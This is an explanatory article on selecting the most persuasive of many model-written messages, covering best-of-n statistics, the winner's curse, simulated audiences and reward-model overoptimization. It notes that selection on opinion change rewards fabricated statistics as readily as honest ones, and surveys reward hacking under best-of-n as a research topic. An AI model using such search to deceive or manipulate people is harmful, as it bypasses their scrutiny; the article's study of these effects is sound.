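# Persuasion at scale by language models: generating many messages and selecting the most effective

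## Persuasive messages, and what it means to search among them

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write a persuasive message and reword it as many times as asked, at almost no cost. A sender can therefore treat persuasion as a search by generating many versions, estimating which one changes the most minds, and sending only that one.

Suppose a health charity wants public support for a ban on smoking in public places. A staff member asks a language model for 20 versions of a 200-word appeal. One version opens with the harm to bar workers' lungs, another with what smoking costs hospitals. The charity scores each version on how much it is likely to shift a reader's opinion, then emails only the top scorer to its whole mailing list.

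The procedure has three parts: candidates, a scorer and a selection rule. The candidates are versions of a message with the same persuasive purpose, and the sender will use one of them. The same prompt can produce different candidates because a language model picks each next word partly at random. Users can adjust that randomness with a setting called temperature, and they can get more variety by rewording the prompt. The scorer ranks the candidates, and it might be a second language model, a predictor trained on past results, or an experiment on real people. The charity uses the simplest selection rule, which is to keep the top-ranked candidate and drop the rest. This is called best-of-n selection, where n is the number of candidates. *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on computational persuasion, treats writing persuasive text and judging it as separate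 roles for AI, and notes that current systems still struggle to detect and classify persuasion reliably.

Most people instead ask a model once and use the answer they get. That answer is an unselected output, in effect a random draw from the same pool as the charity's 20 versions, so it could be as good as the best of them or as bad as the worst. Generating and scoring 20 versions improves on asking once only if the versions differ in how well they persuade readers and the scorer detects at least some of that difference.

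People were comparing versions of a message long before language models existed. In *Scientific Advertising*, Claude Hopkins (1923) described how mail-order firms put keyed coupons in their adverts and traced the replies to work out what each advert cost per reply and per dollar of sales. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) describes how, ninety years after Hopkins, the American website Upworthy ran a randomised trial for every article it published, showing different visitors different pairings of headline and image and counting the clicks. Political campaigns test their messages too. One limit on all this testing was the supply of versions. According to *When curiosity gaps backfire*, an Upworthy test usually compared four or five, and staff had to think up each one.

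Language models removed most of that limit. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) describes a political persuasion experiment that needed 100 appeals for a smoking ban. The researchers recruited people online to write 50 of them, required at least 125 words from each person, and promised $100 to whoever wrote the most persuasive appeal. They generated the other 50 by running one prompt through GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on a single day in October 2022. A model can write twenty versions of a message in seconds, but finding out which one works best on people still requires testing them on people or some substitute.

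### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

A persuasive effect is the average change in opinion or behaviour that a message causes, measured against a control group that did not read it. Researchers need the control group because opinions differ and change for reasons unrelated to the message. They assign participants at random so that the groups start out alike on average. Any later difference between the groups comes from the message or from chance, and chance matters less as the groups grow.

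Bai and colleagues measured the effect of persuasive messages in three experiments with 4,829 Americans. Participants first rated their support for a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then read a persuasive message, while the control group read an irrelevant text, on a topic such as the history of skiing. Everyone then rated the policy again. Appeals written by the model raised support for a smoking ban by 3.62 points more than the control text did. The effect was 1.81 points for a ban on assault weapons, a far more polarised subject in the United States, and 3.15 points across four other policies. Appeals by lay writers did about as well, at 3.36 points on smoking and 2.35 on weapons. Each reader of a model-written smoking appeal got one of 50 at random, so 3.62 points is the average effect of unselected messages.

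Researchers usually report such effects in percentage points. A 4-point effect means that the average answer moved by 4 on a 100-point scale, not that four readers in a hundred changed sides. That average could result from many people shifting slightly or a few shifting a lot.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, with 25,982 participants and 720 messages from 24 models on ten American policy issues. According to their preprint, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), each participant was randomly assigned an issue and then a group, with a 75% chance of a model-written message, a 5% chance of a human-written one and a 20% chance of no message (the control group). People in the first group were then randomly assigned a model and one of the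 three messages it had written on their issue. All participants answered four questions about the issue on a 0–100 scale. The effect of a message is the average answer among its readers minus the average in the control group. This effect was 5.77 points for a model of average size in the sample.

That is higher than the figures from Bai and colleagues, but the two experiments differ in models, issues and control groups, and Hackenburg and colleagues chose issues because earlier work had shown that people could be persuaded on them. Both teams also took their measurements straight after participants read the messages. The participants were paid and had a reason to read to the end, so the charity's email will get less attention.

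The choice of outcome can also change which message ranks first. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) studied conversations between people and AI and found that changes in attitude and behaviour were uncorrelated. Prompting the model to fill the conversation with information about the issue was among the most effective strategies for shifting attitudes and the least effective for shifting behaviour, such as signing a petition. If the same holds for single messages, a charity that wants signatures but ranks its 20 appeals by stated support could send the wrong one.

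### Persuasion and manipulation

A persuasive effect measures how much a message changed people's opinions, regardless of how it did so. Two of the charity's candidate messages might each shift opinion by 4 points, one by citing real rates of lung disease among bar staff and the other by making the rates up. A scorer that measures only opinion change will rank them equally.

Manipulation is usually distinguished from persuasion in general. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any influence that aims to change someone's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts and sound reasons, so it succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation gets around that scrutiny by misrepresenting information or by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts. The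 study treats deception, or deliberately causing false beliefs, as one kind of manipulation. It excludes coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options, and nudging, which changes how the options are laid out.

Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to think a decision through, and in their view it occurs with every manipulative attempt. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt works and leaves the person worse off. An experiment that measures changes in belief or behaviour can detect possible outcome harm, but finding process harm requires examining what the model wrote. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants, the frequency of manipulative tactics in a model's replies did not consistently predict how much people changed their beliefs or behaviour. A sender who selects the most effective message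 therefore cannot assume that it is the most manipulative candidate, or that it is free of manipulation.

*The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) points out that persuasion may use manipulative means even when it serves a good cause, such as healthier behaviour or better learning. An invented statistic about smoking would be an example.

The boundary between manipulation and legitimate influence is also less clear than the definitions suggest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influence without the target's full awareness or understanding, and adds that researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart. For example, a story about a dying smoker can be true and relevant to the policy but chosen because it upsets people, and people could disagree about whether it exploits a weakness or offers a vivid reason. A workable definition can start from lies and fabricated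 evidence, which are easier to classify. It defines manipulation as influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses, rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect.

### How persuasive a model's first answer is

Measuring what a search adds requires knowing how persuasive a model's messages are without one. The obvious comparison is with messages written by people. In *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled experiments that compared the two directly. They screened 112 records and kept seven studies, with 12 comparisons and 17,422 participants. They found no reliable difference, with a pooled Hedges' g of 0.02 in the models' favour (95% interval −0.048 to 0.093).

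Hedges' g is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers (how widely individual answers vary), with a small correction for small samples. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, a g of 0.02 is half a point, and the interval would run from about 1.2 points in favour of human writers to 2.3 points in favour of models. A g of zero means that models and humans were equally persuasive, though the messages may still have had an effect.

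The estimate is based on a search for studies that ended in May 2025, and the models tested, from GPT-3 to Claude Sonnet 3.7, are all old by now. It also combines single messages with conversations, which made up five of the 12 comparisons and can differ considerably in effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Hölbling and colleagues tried to separate the effects of format, model and subject in one combined analysis, which found conversations considerably more persuasive. But that analysis fits five predictors to 12 data points, and they warn that it may be overfitted.

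Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSynthesis*, built a system of AI agents that carries out an entire meta-analysis, and tested it on nearly the same question as the 2025 analysis, which two of them had worked on. The system pooled 20 effect sizes from eight studies and found a small but statistically clear advantage for the models (g = 0.143, interval 0.059 to 0.226). Five of the studies had been in the earlier analysis. One of the three new ones was included by mistake, since it measured which messages people preferred, not whether the messages persuaded them. Taherinezhad and colleagues count the two results as similar because they differ by less than 0.20, a tolerance they take from earlier work on reanalyses. That seems generous, since 0.20 is larger than either estimate and only the earlier interval includes zero. The pooled evidence supports parity or a slight advantage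 for the models, but not much more. The evidence from live text conversation favors the models more strongly, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that frontier models did better than expert human persuaders.

There is some reason to expect slower progress for single messages. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the largest models of 2024 were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size, and none of the 24 models wrote messages that were significantly more persuasive than the human-written ones. The weak models differed from the rest mostly in whether they wrote coherent text on the right topic and the right side, which the best models already did every time. This is evidence only about size, because the researchers did not train or tune any of the models to persuade.

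Results vary a good deal around the averages. Hölbling and colleagues found an I² of 76% across their 12 comparisons, meaning that about three quarters of the variation in results reflects real differences rather than sampling noise. In the newer analysis, the figure is 88%. Someone who has to accept whatever the model produces can go by the average, but how far the best results lie above it matters more to someone who can choose.

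Variation between studies is only a rough guide to that, however, because the studies differ in subject, audience, model and format all at once. A charity with one policy to promote cannot choose most of those, but it can choose the wording. It therefore needs to know the spread of true effects among messages with the same purpose, meaning the standard deviation of their persuasive effects with measurement noise removed. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, each model-written message had about 27 readers on average, so many messages must have looked strong or weak by luck. After statistical adjustment for this noise, the estimated spread between individual messages was still 3.42 points, compared with 2.32 points between issues and only 0.98 between models after accounting for model size.

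A standard deviation of 3.42 points is large relative to an average effect of 5.77. If the true effects follow a bell curve, then for a typical issue and model about one message in six has an effect of more than 9 points, and about one in six has an effect of less than 2.5. Not all of that range is available to the charity, because the sample included very small models, some of whose messages were incoherent or off topic. These failures widen the spread at the bottom without adding better messages at the top. The spread is probably narrower among 20 competent appeals from one good model.

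## How much is gained by picking the best of many

The gain from choosing among candidate messages depends on how many there are, how much their true effects differ, and how closely the scorer's ranking matches the true one. If the true effects follow a bell curve, a short formula combines these three factors.

### The gain with a perfect scorer

Suppose first that the scorer makes no mistakes. The candidates' true effects have an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ, which is the spread of true effects. A sender who uses an unselected output gets an effect of μ on average. A sender who draws n candidates independently and uses the best one gets, on average,

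μ + σ · m(n)

Here m(n) is the average value of the largest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. Any other bell curve is this one stretched by σ and shifted by μ, which does not change which draw is largest, so the formula holds for all bell curves.

The value of m(n) is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.63 for 12, 1.87 for 20, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) closely approximates m(n) for any n from 2 to 100 million as (0.2069 · ln ln n + 0.942)⁴, where ln is the natural logarithm.

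The expected gain from picking the best of n candidates, m(n), grows very slowly. Picking the best of 20 gains 1.87 standard deviations over a single candidate, and the next 980 candidates add only 1.37 more. It takes about 450 candidates for the best one to average three standard deviations above the mean, and about 18,000 for it to average four, because a bell curve thins out quickly at the edges. For large n, m(n) is close to √(2 ln n), though this overestimates the gain, giving 3.72 for 1,000 candidates instead of 3.24. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper on random graphs, includes the next term in the expansion, which lowers the estimate to 3.27.

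The gain is also proportional to σ. When σ is 0.5 points, picking the best of 20 candidates with a perfect scorer adds 0.93 points. With the σ of 3.42 points that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated, it would add 6.4 points, although failed messages from weak models inflate that estimate.

### The gain with an imperfect scorer

Real scorers make mistakes. Let ρ be the correlation between the scores and the true effects, which is 1 if the scores track the effects perfectly and 0 if they carry no information. If scores and effects are both normal, a candidate that scores one standard deviation above average has a true effect that is, on average, only ρ standard deviations above average. The winner's score is m(n) standard deviations above average, so its expected effect is

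μ + ρ · σ · m(n)

The table below applies this to messages with an average effect of 1 point and a spread of 0.5. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the spread for American campaign advertisements was also roughly half the average effect.

| Candidates | m(n) | Perfect scorer | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
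| 12 | 1.63 | 1.81 | 1.57 | 1.24 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.93 | 1.65 | 1.28 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.25 | 1.88 | 1.38 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.62 | 2.13 | 1.49 |

With a fairly good scorer (ρ = 0.7), 20 candidates give an expected effect of 1.65 points. With a poor one (ρ = 0.3), 1,000 candidates give 1.49, and it would take more than 80,000 to reach 1.65. Doubling ρ doubles the gain from selection, while doubling the number of candidates from 1,000 to 2,000 raises it by about 6%. When messages cost almost nothing to generate, extra money is therefore usually better spent on improving the scorer.

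The gain from selection depends on how well scores correlate with persuasiveness among candidates written for the same purpose. A scorer could do well on a mixed set of messages just by recognising that people are easier to persuade about smoking than about guns, but that would not help the charity choose among 20 appeals for a smoking ban.

### The winner's curse

The winning message usually performs worse in use than it did in testing, because a message can score highest by being effective, by being lucky in the measurement, or both. Even if a sender tests three messages that have no effect, each measured with a standard error of one point, the highest-scoring one will appear to have an effect of 0.85 points on average.

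The size of the disappointment follows from the same quantities. Suppose the scorer is an experiment that measures each message's effect with random error but no bias, and the error has a standard deviation of s. The scores then vary more than the true effects do, with a variance of σ² + s². The correlation between the two is ρ = σ/√(σ² + s²), so that

ρ² = σ² / (σ² + s²)

The winner's measured advantage over the average candidate is m(n) standard deviations of the scores, or σ · m(n)/ρ. Its true advantage is ρ · σ · m(n), so on average the true advantage is ρ² times the measured one.

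With 20 candidates and ρ = 0.7, the charity's winning message appears to be 1.33 points better than the average candidate but is actually 0.65 points better. The charity therefore expects an effect of 2.33 points and gets 1.65. The overestimate is much larger with the poor scorer and 1,000 candidates, where the predicted effect is 6.40 points and the actual effect is 1.49.

This ratio appears wherever people select on noisy scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives it for language models optimised against a reward model, which is trained on recorded outcomes to predict how well an output will do. *SAGE* (2026), which describes a system that improves prompts over repeated rounds of testing, uses it to discount the measured improvement in each round. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues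 at Meta, 2026) describes the same bias in the company's product experiments. The versions that Meta launches tend to have overestimated effects, most of all when the tests are too small to measure effects precisely.

The usual correction for overestimating the best candidate is shrinkage, which pulls each measured effect towards the average of all candidates. If every candidate had the same number of readers, shrinkage lowers the forecast for the best one but doesn't change the ranking. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes error in the estimate from the loss caused by choosing the wrong option, which depends only on the choice. A charity that has already decided to send an email loses nothing by overestimating its best version, but one deciding whether the email justifies a large advertising budget could lose a lot.

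Shrinking measured effects toward the pool's average can change which message ranks first when some measurements are more precise than others. Suppose the true effects in a pool average 1 point, with a standard deviation of 0.5. One message has a measured effect of 2.0 points with a standard error of 1, and another has a measured effect of 1.5 points with a standard error of 0.3. The best estimates of their true effects are 1.20 and 1.37 points, so the sender should choose the second message even though its measured effect is lower.

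### Where variety comes from

The sender partly controls the spread σ. If a model returned the same appeal 20 times, even a perfect scorer would gain nothing, and near-copies are only a little better. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* notes in its mathematical preliminaries that the expected maximum of a set of normal draws cannot rise when the typical differences between them shrink. In the simplest case, the effects of any two candidates have the same correlation r, perhaps because all the candidates make the same argument. The gain is then multiplied by √(1 − r). At r = 0.75 it is half what independent candidates would give, so 20 similar appeals gain more than three independent ones would, but less than four.

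Raising the temperature is the easiest way to get variety, but the model may just reword the same argument, and very high settings produce nonsense. Asking for different strategies is more likely to change what the message argues. A charity, for example, could request a bar worker's story, a cost estimate and an appeal to parents, and send each request to several models.

Variety helps a sender more when the scorer is good. Suppose a bolder set of prompts lowers the average effect from 1 point to 0.8 but raises the spread from 0.5 to 0.8. With 20 candidates and ρ = 0.7, the expected effect of the winner rises from 1.65 to 1.85 points. With ρ = 0.3, it falls slightly, from 1.28 to 1.25, because the scorer misses too many of the good messages to offset the lower average. A sender who generates only one message loses 0.2 points on average.

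The charity could also test 20 appeals, then have the model write 20 new versions of the best one. Suppose the new versions are as good as the winner on average, with half the original spread, and the charity measures them as precisely as before. The second round then raises the expected effect from 1.65 to about 1.86 points, compared with 1.76 from testing 40 appeals in a single round. This advantage depends on the rewrites keeping whatever made the winner work, which is optimistic when neither the charity nor the model has identified what that was. The best candidate is also harder to identify in the second round, because the differences between candidates have halved while the noise has stayed the same, so ρ drops from 0.7 to 0.44.

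In a conversation, a system can also draft several replies, simulate how the person might respond to each, and send the one that leads to the best predicted outcome. Five options at each of ten turns make almost 10 million possible conversations, too many to write out separately. But errors in the simulation build up from turn to turn, so scores for distant outcomes are probably less accurate. A simpler version builds a single text in blocks of words, choosing the best of several continuations after each block. According to *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), this blockwise method generally gets a similar score to choosing among complete texts, for a similar departure from the model's usual output, with a tenth as many candidates per choice.

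*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected a large set of open-ended prompts from natural use and found that, by default, individual models repeat themselves and different models give similar answers to the same prompt. If this holds for persuasive messages, using several models adds less variety than one might expect. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) generally found the same effect across languages, with its size depending much more on how well a model handles a language than on features of the language itself.

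Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute much of the original evidence. In the best-known example, answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" were reported to fall into two clusters, but their reanalysis using several methods contradicts this. They also object that the original comparison was with answers to unrelated prompts, and any two answers to the same prompt will look alike next to those. Some sameness remained under a stricter comparison, and they leave open whether the larger effect is real.

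The dispute over the baseline matters less to a sender than to someone worried about human creativity, because the charity's candidates all answer the same request and will resemble each other whether or not models are unusually repetitive. The more useful finding is that Schaeffer and colleagues could reliably increase the diversity of answers by changing the prompt. But these studies compare texts, and two appeals with different wording can have the same effect on readers, so a sender can learn σ only by measuring effects.

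### How far selection moves a model's output

Best-of-n selection leaves the model itself unchanged, but the messages that come out of the process are no longer typical of it. Researchers measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each message that selection might produce, they take the logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made it, then average over the selected messages. A divergence of zero means that selection changed nothing. For best-of-n, the standard bound is

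KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to 2.05 for 20 candidates, 3.62 for 100 and 5.91 for 1,000.

The formula comes from ranking everything the model could write by score. If u is the share of outputs that score below a given message, an unselected message is equally likely to have any u between 0 and 1. A message wins only if the other n − 1 candidates all score lower, so selection multiplies the likelihood of a message at position u by n · uⁿ⁻¹. The average logarithm of this factor among winners is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

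Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the divergence. They used the example of a model with two equally likely outputs. However many candidates the sender draws, selection can at most produce the better output every time, a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69, but the formula's value keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice, as with 200-word appeals.

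Selection can make a particular message at most n times as likely, because n · uⁿ⁻¹ is never more than n. If a model writes a certain kind of message once in a million attempts, a search through 1,000 candidates will find one only about once in a thousand searches, no matter how highly the scorer would rate it. Training a model to persuade does not have this limit and can make rare messages common.

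In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) model the true quality of outputs as a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They show that a method that changes the output distribution by a divergence of K can raise average quality by at most σ√(2K). For best-of-n with 1,000 candidates, that limit is 3.44σ, and selection with a perfect scorer gains 3.24σ, about 94% of the limit.

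Reports of best-of-n often give a win rate instead, which is how often the selected output beats an unselected one. This rate can be high even when the effect is small. Beirami and colleagues show that, by the scorer's own ranking, it can be at most n/(n + 1), or about 95% for 20 candidates. With ρ = 0.7, the selected message would truly be better about 85% of the time, but the average gain in the charity's case would still be only 0.65 points.

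### When effects do not follow a bell curve

All the figures for m(n) assume a normal distribution, and the assumption matters more as n grows. The best of 20 depends on roughly the top 5% of what the model can write, which a test of a few hundred messages can describe reasonably well. The same test would have almost no data on the top 0.1%, which determines the best of 1,000.

True effects may have a ceiling, because a few paragraphs can only move a reader so far and nobody can go above 100 on a 100-point scale. As an extreme case, suppose the effects are spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum. The best of 20 messages is then 1.57 standard deviations above average, not far from the 1.87 expected under a normal distribution. But the best of 1,000 is only 1.73 above, compared with 3.24 under a normal distribution, so almost all the gain comes from the first few dozen candidates.

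If a few messages are far more effective than the rest, the distribution has a heavy upper tail, and large searches gain more than the formula predicts. But the formula predicts improvements at the top that do not exist if much of the spread comes from failed messages, as it may in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues.

The scorer's errors may not be normal either. Experiments with reward models have repeatedly found that a larger search can make the expected result worse. With normal errors, a larger search could waste money but could not have this effect, because ρ · σ · m(n) rises with every extra candidate as long as ρ is above zero.

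### When more selection makes the result worse

In 2022, Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of how the quality of the selected answer changes as a language model generates more answers to choose from. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its judgements, then used the smaller models' scores to pick the best of n answers. As n increased, the true quality of the selected answers rose at first, then levelled off and fell.

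For best-of-n, the gain in true quality fitted the formula d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, α sets the initial improvement and β sets the later decline. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using searches of up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality declined less under heavy selection. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The larger of two language models gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with.

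Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to selection pushing answers outside the range that the reward model had learned from. Ordinary noise cannot explain it. In their example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and a large enough search will find answers that are much too long. A scorer of persuasive messages could make the same mistake with statistics. The appeal with the most figures might well be the most convincing of 20, but among 10,000 it might be a list of numbers that readers would not finish.

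If a false statistic persuades readers, however, it raises both the score and the true effect, so the problem would not show up in any of these formulas.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly general conditions, true quality under best-of-n changes direction at most once as n grows. It can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A sender who can measure true effects at several values of n therefore doesn't have to worry about a second peak at a larger n.

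Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain when the rise and fall occurs for questions that have a right answer. They treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If correct answers score better on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more, small searches favour the correct answers and large ones favour the wrong answers. With normal scores, the turning point is near

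n* = exp(D² / 2S²)

where D is the gap between the two average scores and S is the gap between their standard deviations. If D is 1 and S is 0.3, the turning point is about 260 candidates. If S is 0.4, it is about 23. Such a small change in S makes so much difference that a sender could hardly guess a safe number in advance.

Yano and colleagues tested the theory on 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model, mostly in mathematics and programming, using highly ranked reward models to score the answers. Correct answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had more variable ones, a combination that in theory makes accuracy fall as the pool of answers grows. Accuracy did fall in some settings, while in others it kept rising or levelled off. The theory does not yet cover open-ended tasks such as persuasion, where messages are not right or wrong, but the same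 logic could apply to any pool that mixes solid messages with odd ones that the scorer sometimes badly overrates.

Training the scorer on more data improves results, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues trained small reward models as scorers on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a model with 70 billion parameters, and used them to select from up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The best result grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain. Their theory also implies that the number of candidates worth generating grows roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons used to train the scorer.

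Soft best-of-n selects less aggressively than ordinary best-of-n. It picks at random among the candidates but favours those with higher scores, so it relies less on the single top score. Khalaf and colleagues found that methods of this kind, once tuned, clearly beat ordinary best-of-n, but the tuning requires some measurements of true quality. The results were weaker in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which tested models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. With 75 candidates, soft selection helped only modestly, and no single setting was best for both safety and task completion. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy under ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew, while accuracy under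 the cautious version kept improving.

None of these experiments measured changes of opinion, so the charity cannot use them to work out how many appeals are too many. It can find out by testing the winner again on new readers, alongside a few candidates picked at random. The luck that helped the winner come top in the first test does not carry over to the second, so if the winner does no better than the random picks, the charity has gained nothing by searching.

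## Scoring messages with language models instead of people

Testing 20 appeals on real readers takes time and money, which the charity may be short of. A language model can score all 20 in minutes by predicting how readers would react. The charity can use it as a judge, which compares appeals in pairs and picks the more persuasive one, or as a simulated audience, which answers a survey the way many different readers might.

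### Comparing candidates in pairs

The charity writes a prompt that describes the policy and the intended readers, presents two of the appeals, and asks the model which would shift those readers' opinions more. It repeats this with other pairs and uses the model's choices to rank the appeals.

Comparing each of 20 appeals with every other takes 190 comparisons, after which the charity can count wins. A single-elimination tournament needs only 19, because each comparison eliminates one appeal, but it is less reliable because a single mistake can eliminate the best one. In a tournament of 16, the best appeal has to win four comparisons in a row. If the judge picks the better appeal 80% of the time, the best one wins the tournament about 41% of the time. If the judge is right only 60% of the time, that falls to 13%, compared with 6% for a random pick. Another strong appeal may win instead, so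 the harm from missing the best one is smaller than these figures suggest.

The order of the appeals can also affect the result. Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, gave language models pairs of arguments from an online forum and found that the models tended to favour whichever came second. The charity can guard against this by asking about each pair twice, with the order reversed, and ignoring any choice that changes. But if a model always prefers the second text, every pair will end in a tie. Labruna and colleagues dropped direct comparison and had the models score each argument separately from 1 to 10. When two arguments tied, they had a model reword both and scored them again, until one scored higher.

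### Simulating an audience

A simulated audience follows the design of a survey experiment. The charity writes, say, 500 short profiles that match the population it wants to reach in age, education, politics and so on. It gives the model one profile and one appeal, and asks how strongly, from 0 to 100, that person would support a smoking ban after reading the appeal. It repeats this for every combination of profile and appeal, and runs each profile once more with an unrelated text as the control. An appeal's predicted effect is its average answer minus the control average. With 20 appeals and one control text, this takes 10,500 answers.

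*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes this procedure and a variant called a digital twin. The prompt for a twin contains a real person's earlier survey answers or interview transcripts, and the model predicts how that person would respond. Toubia (2025) considers twins a promising alternative to generic profiles, which usually contain little beyond demographic details. But Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a study in which digital twins did not yet reproduce the views of the people behind them. This is a bigger problem for a sender choosing a different message for each recipient than for a charity sending everyone the same email, because mistakes about individuals can cancel out in an average.

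Simulated readers are cheap, so the charity could use 50,000 profiles instead of 500. That would remove random noise from the averages but would not correct mistakes that the model makes about a message every time. Let b be the standard deviation of these systematic errors across messages, s the random variation in individual answers, and k the number of simulated readers per message. If the errors are unrelated to the true effects, the correlation between predicted and true effects is

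ρ = σ / √(σ² + b² + s²/k)

As k grows, the last term approaches zero, but b² does not change. If the systematic errors vary as much as the true effects, ρ cannot rise above 0.71, however many readers the charity simulates.

One such error is to overstate the link between believing a message and sharing it. Choi and Youn (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, found this error when they compared simulated and human answers to questions about misinformation. The simulated answers also depended too much on attitudes and hardly at all on the respondent's personal network. A charity that used simulated respondents to choose an appeal for people to forward could therefore pick the most believable version over the one that people would pass on.

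Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, doubts that replacing survey respondents with language models is a good idea. He distinguishes a measurement, which has to correspond to something that exists, from a forecast, which predicts an outcome that has not happened yet. He has no objection to forecasting an election with a model and without talking to voters. The charity needs a forecast, so the predicted effects have to match what happens when real people read the appeals, but a simulated bar worker doesn't have to think like a real one.

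### Predicting the results of real experiments

Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues compared language models with people in a study published in *Nature* in 2026. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. The original researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the results that worked out. Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, descriptions of hypothetical respondents, the experimental texts and the survey questions, and asked it how those people would answer. They predicted each treatment's effect by comparing the simulated answers across conditions.

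The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects. The correlation was also high for experiments that nobody had published or posted online before GPT-4's training data ended, which suggests that memorized results don't fully explain it. The correlation remained high for several open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

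Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, found much the same in a single large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the measured effects, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts and only 0.07 for GPT-3.5, the previous model. At least on this task, accuracy depended heavily on the choice of model.

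GPT-4 was much worse at predicting how large the effects would be. Its estimates in the *Nature* study were about twice the real effects, according to a commentary by Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology. Doubling every effect doesn't change the ranking, so the charity would still send the same appeal, but it would overestimate the appeal's effect. The winner's curse would add to that error.

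Language models can also underestimate the size of an effect, so dividing every prediction by two is not a safe correction. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* describes a test in which researchers asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to predict how often a typical user would click on headlines from the Upworthy archive of headline trials. Its raw predictions recovered only 39% of the effect the trials had measured on people. A sender who wants to know the size of an effect therefore has to calibrate the simulation on a few messages that real people have read.

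The *Nature* study also covered 15 megastudies, large experiments that each test many interventions against the same outcome. They had 606 effects in total, or about 40 each, compared with about seven per study in the main set. The correlations were lower than in the main set but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts, so choosing among many ways to achieve one goal seems to be hard for both models and experts.

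Bickley points out that combining model predictions with human forecasts gave better results than either alone, as one would expect if people and models make different mistakes. Suppose the charity's staff and a language model each rank appeals with ρ = 0.5, and their errors are unrelated. Averaging their scores gives ρ = 0.63, which increases the gain from selection by about a quarter at almost no cost. The benefit shrinks if the staff and the model share the same misconceptions about readers.

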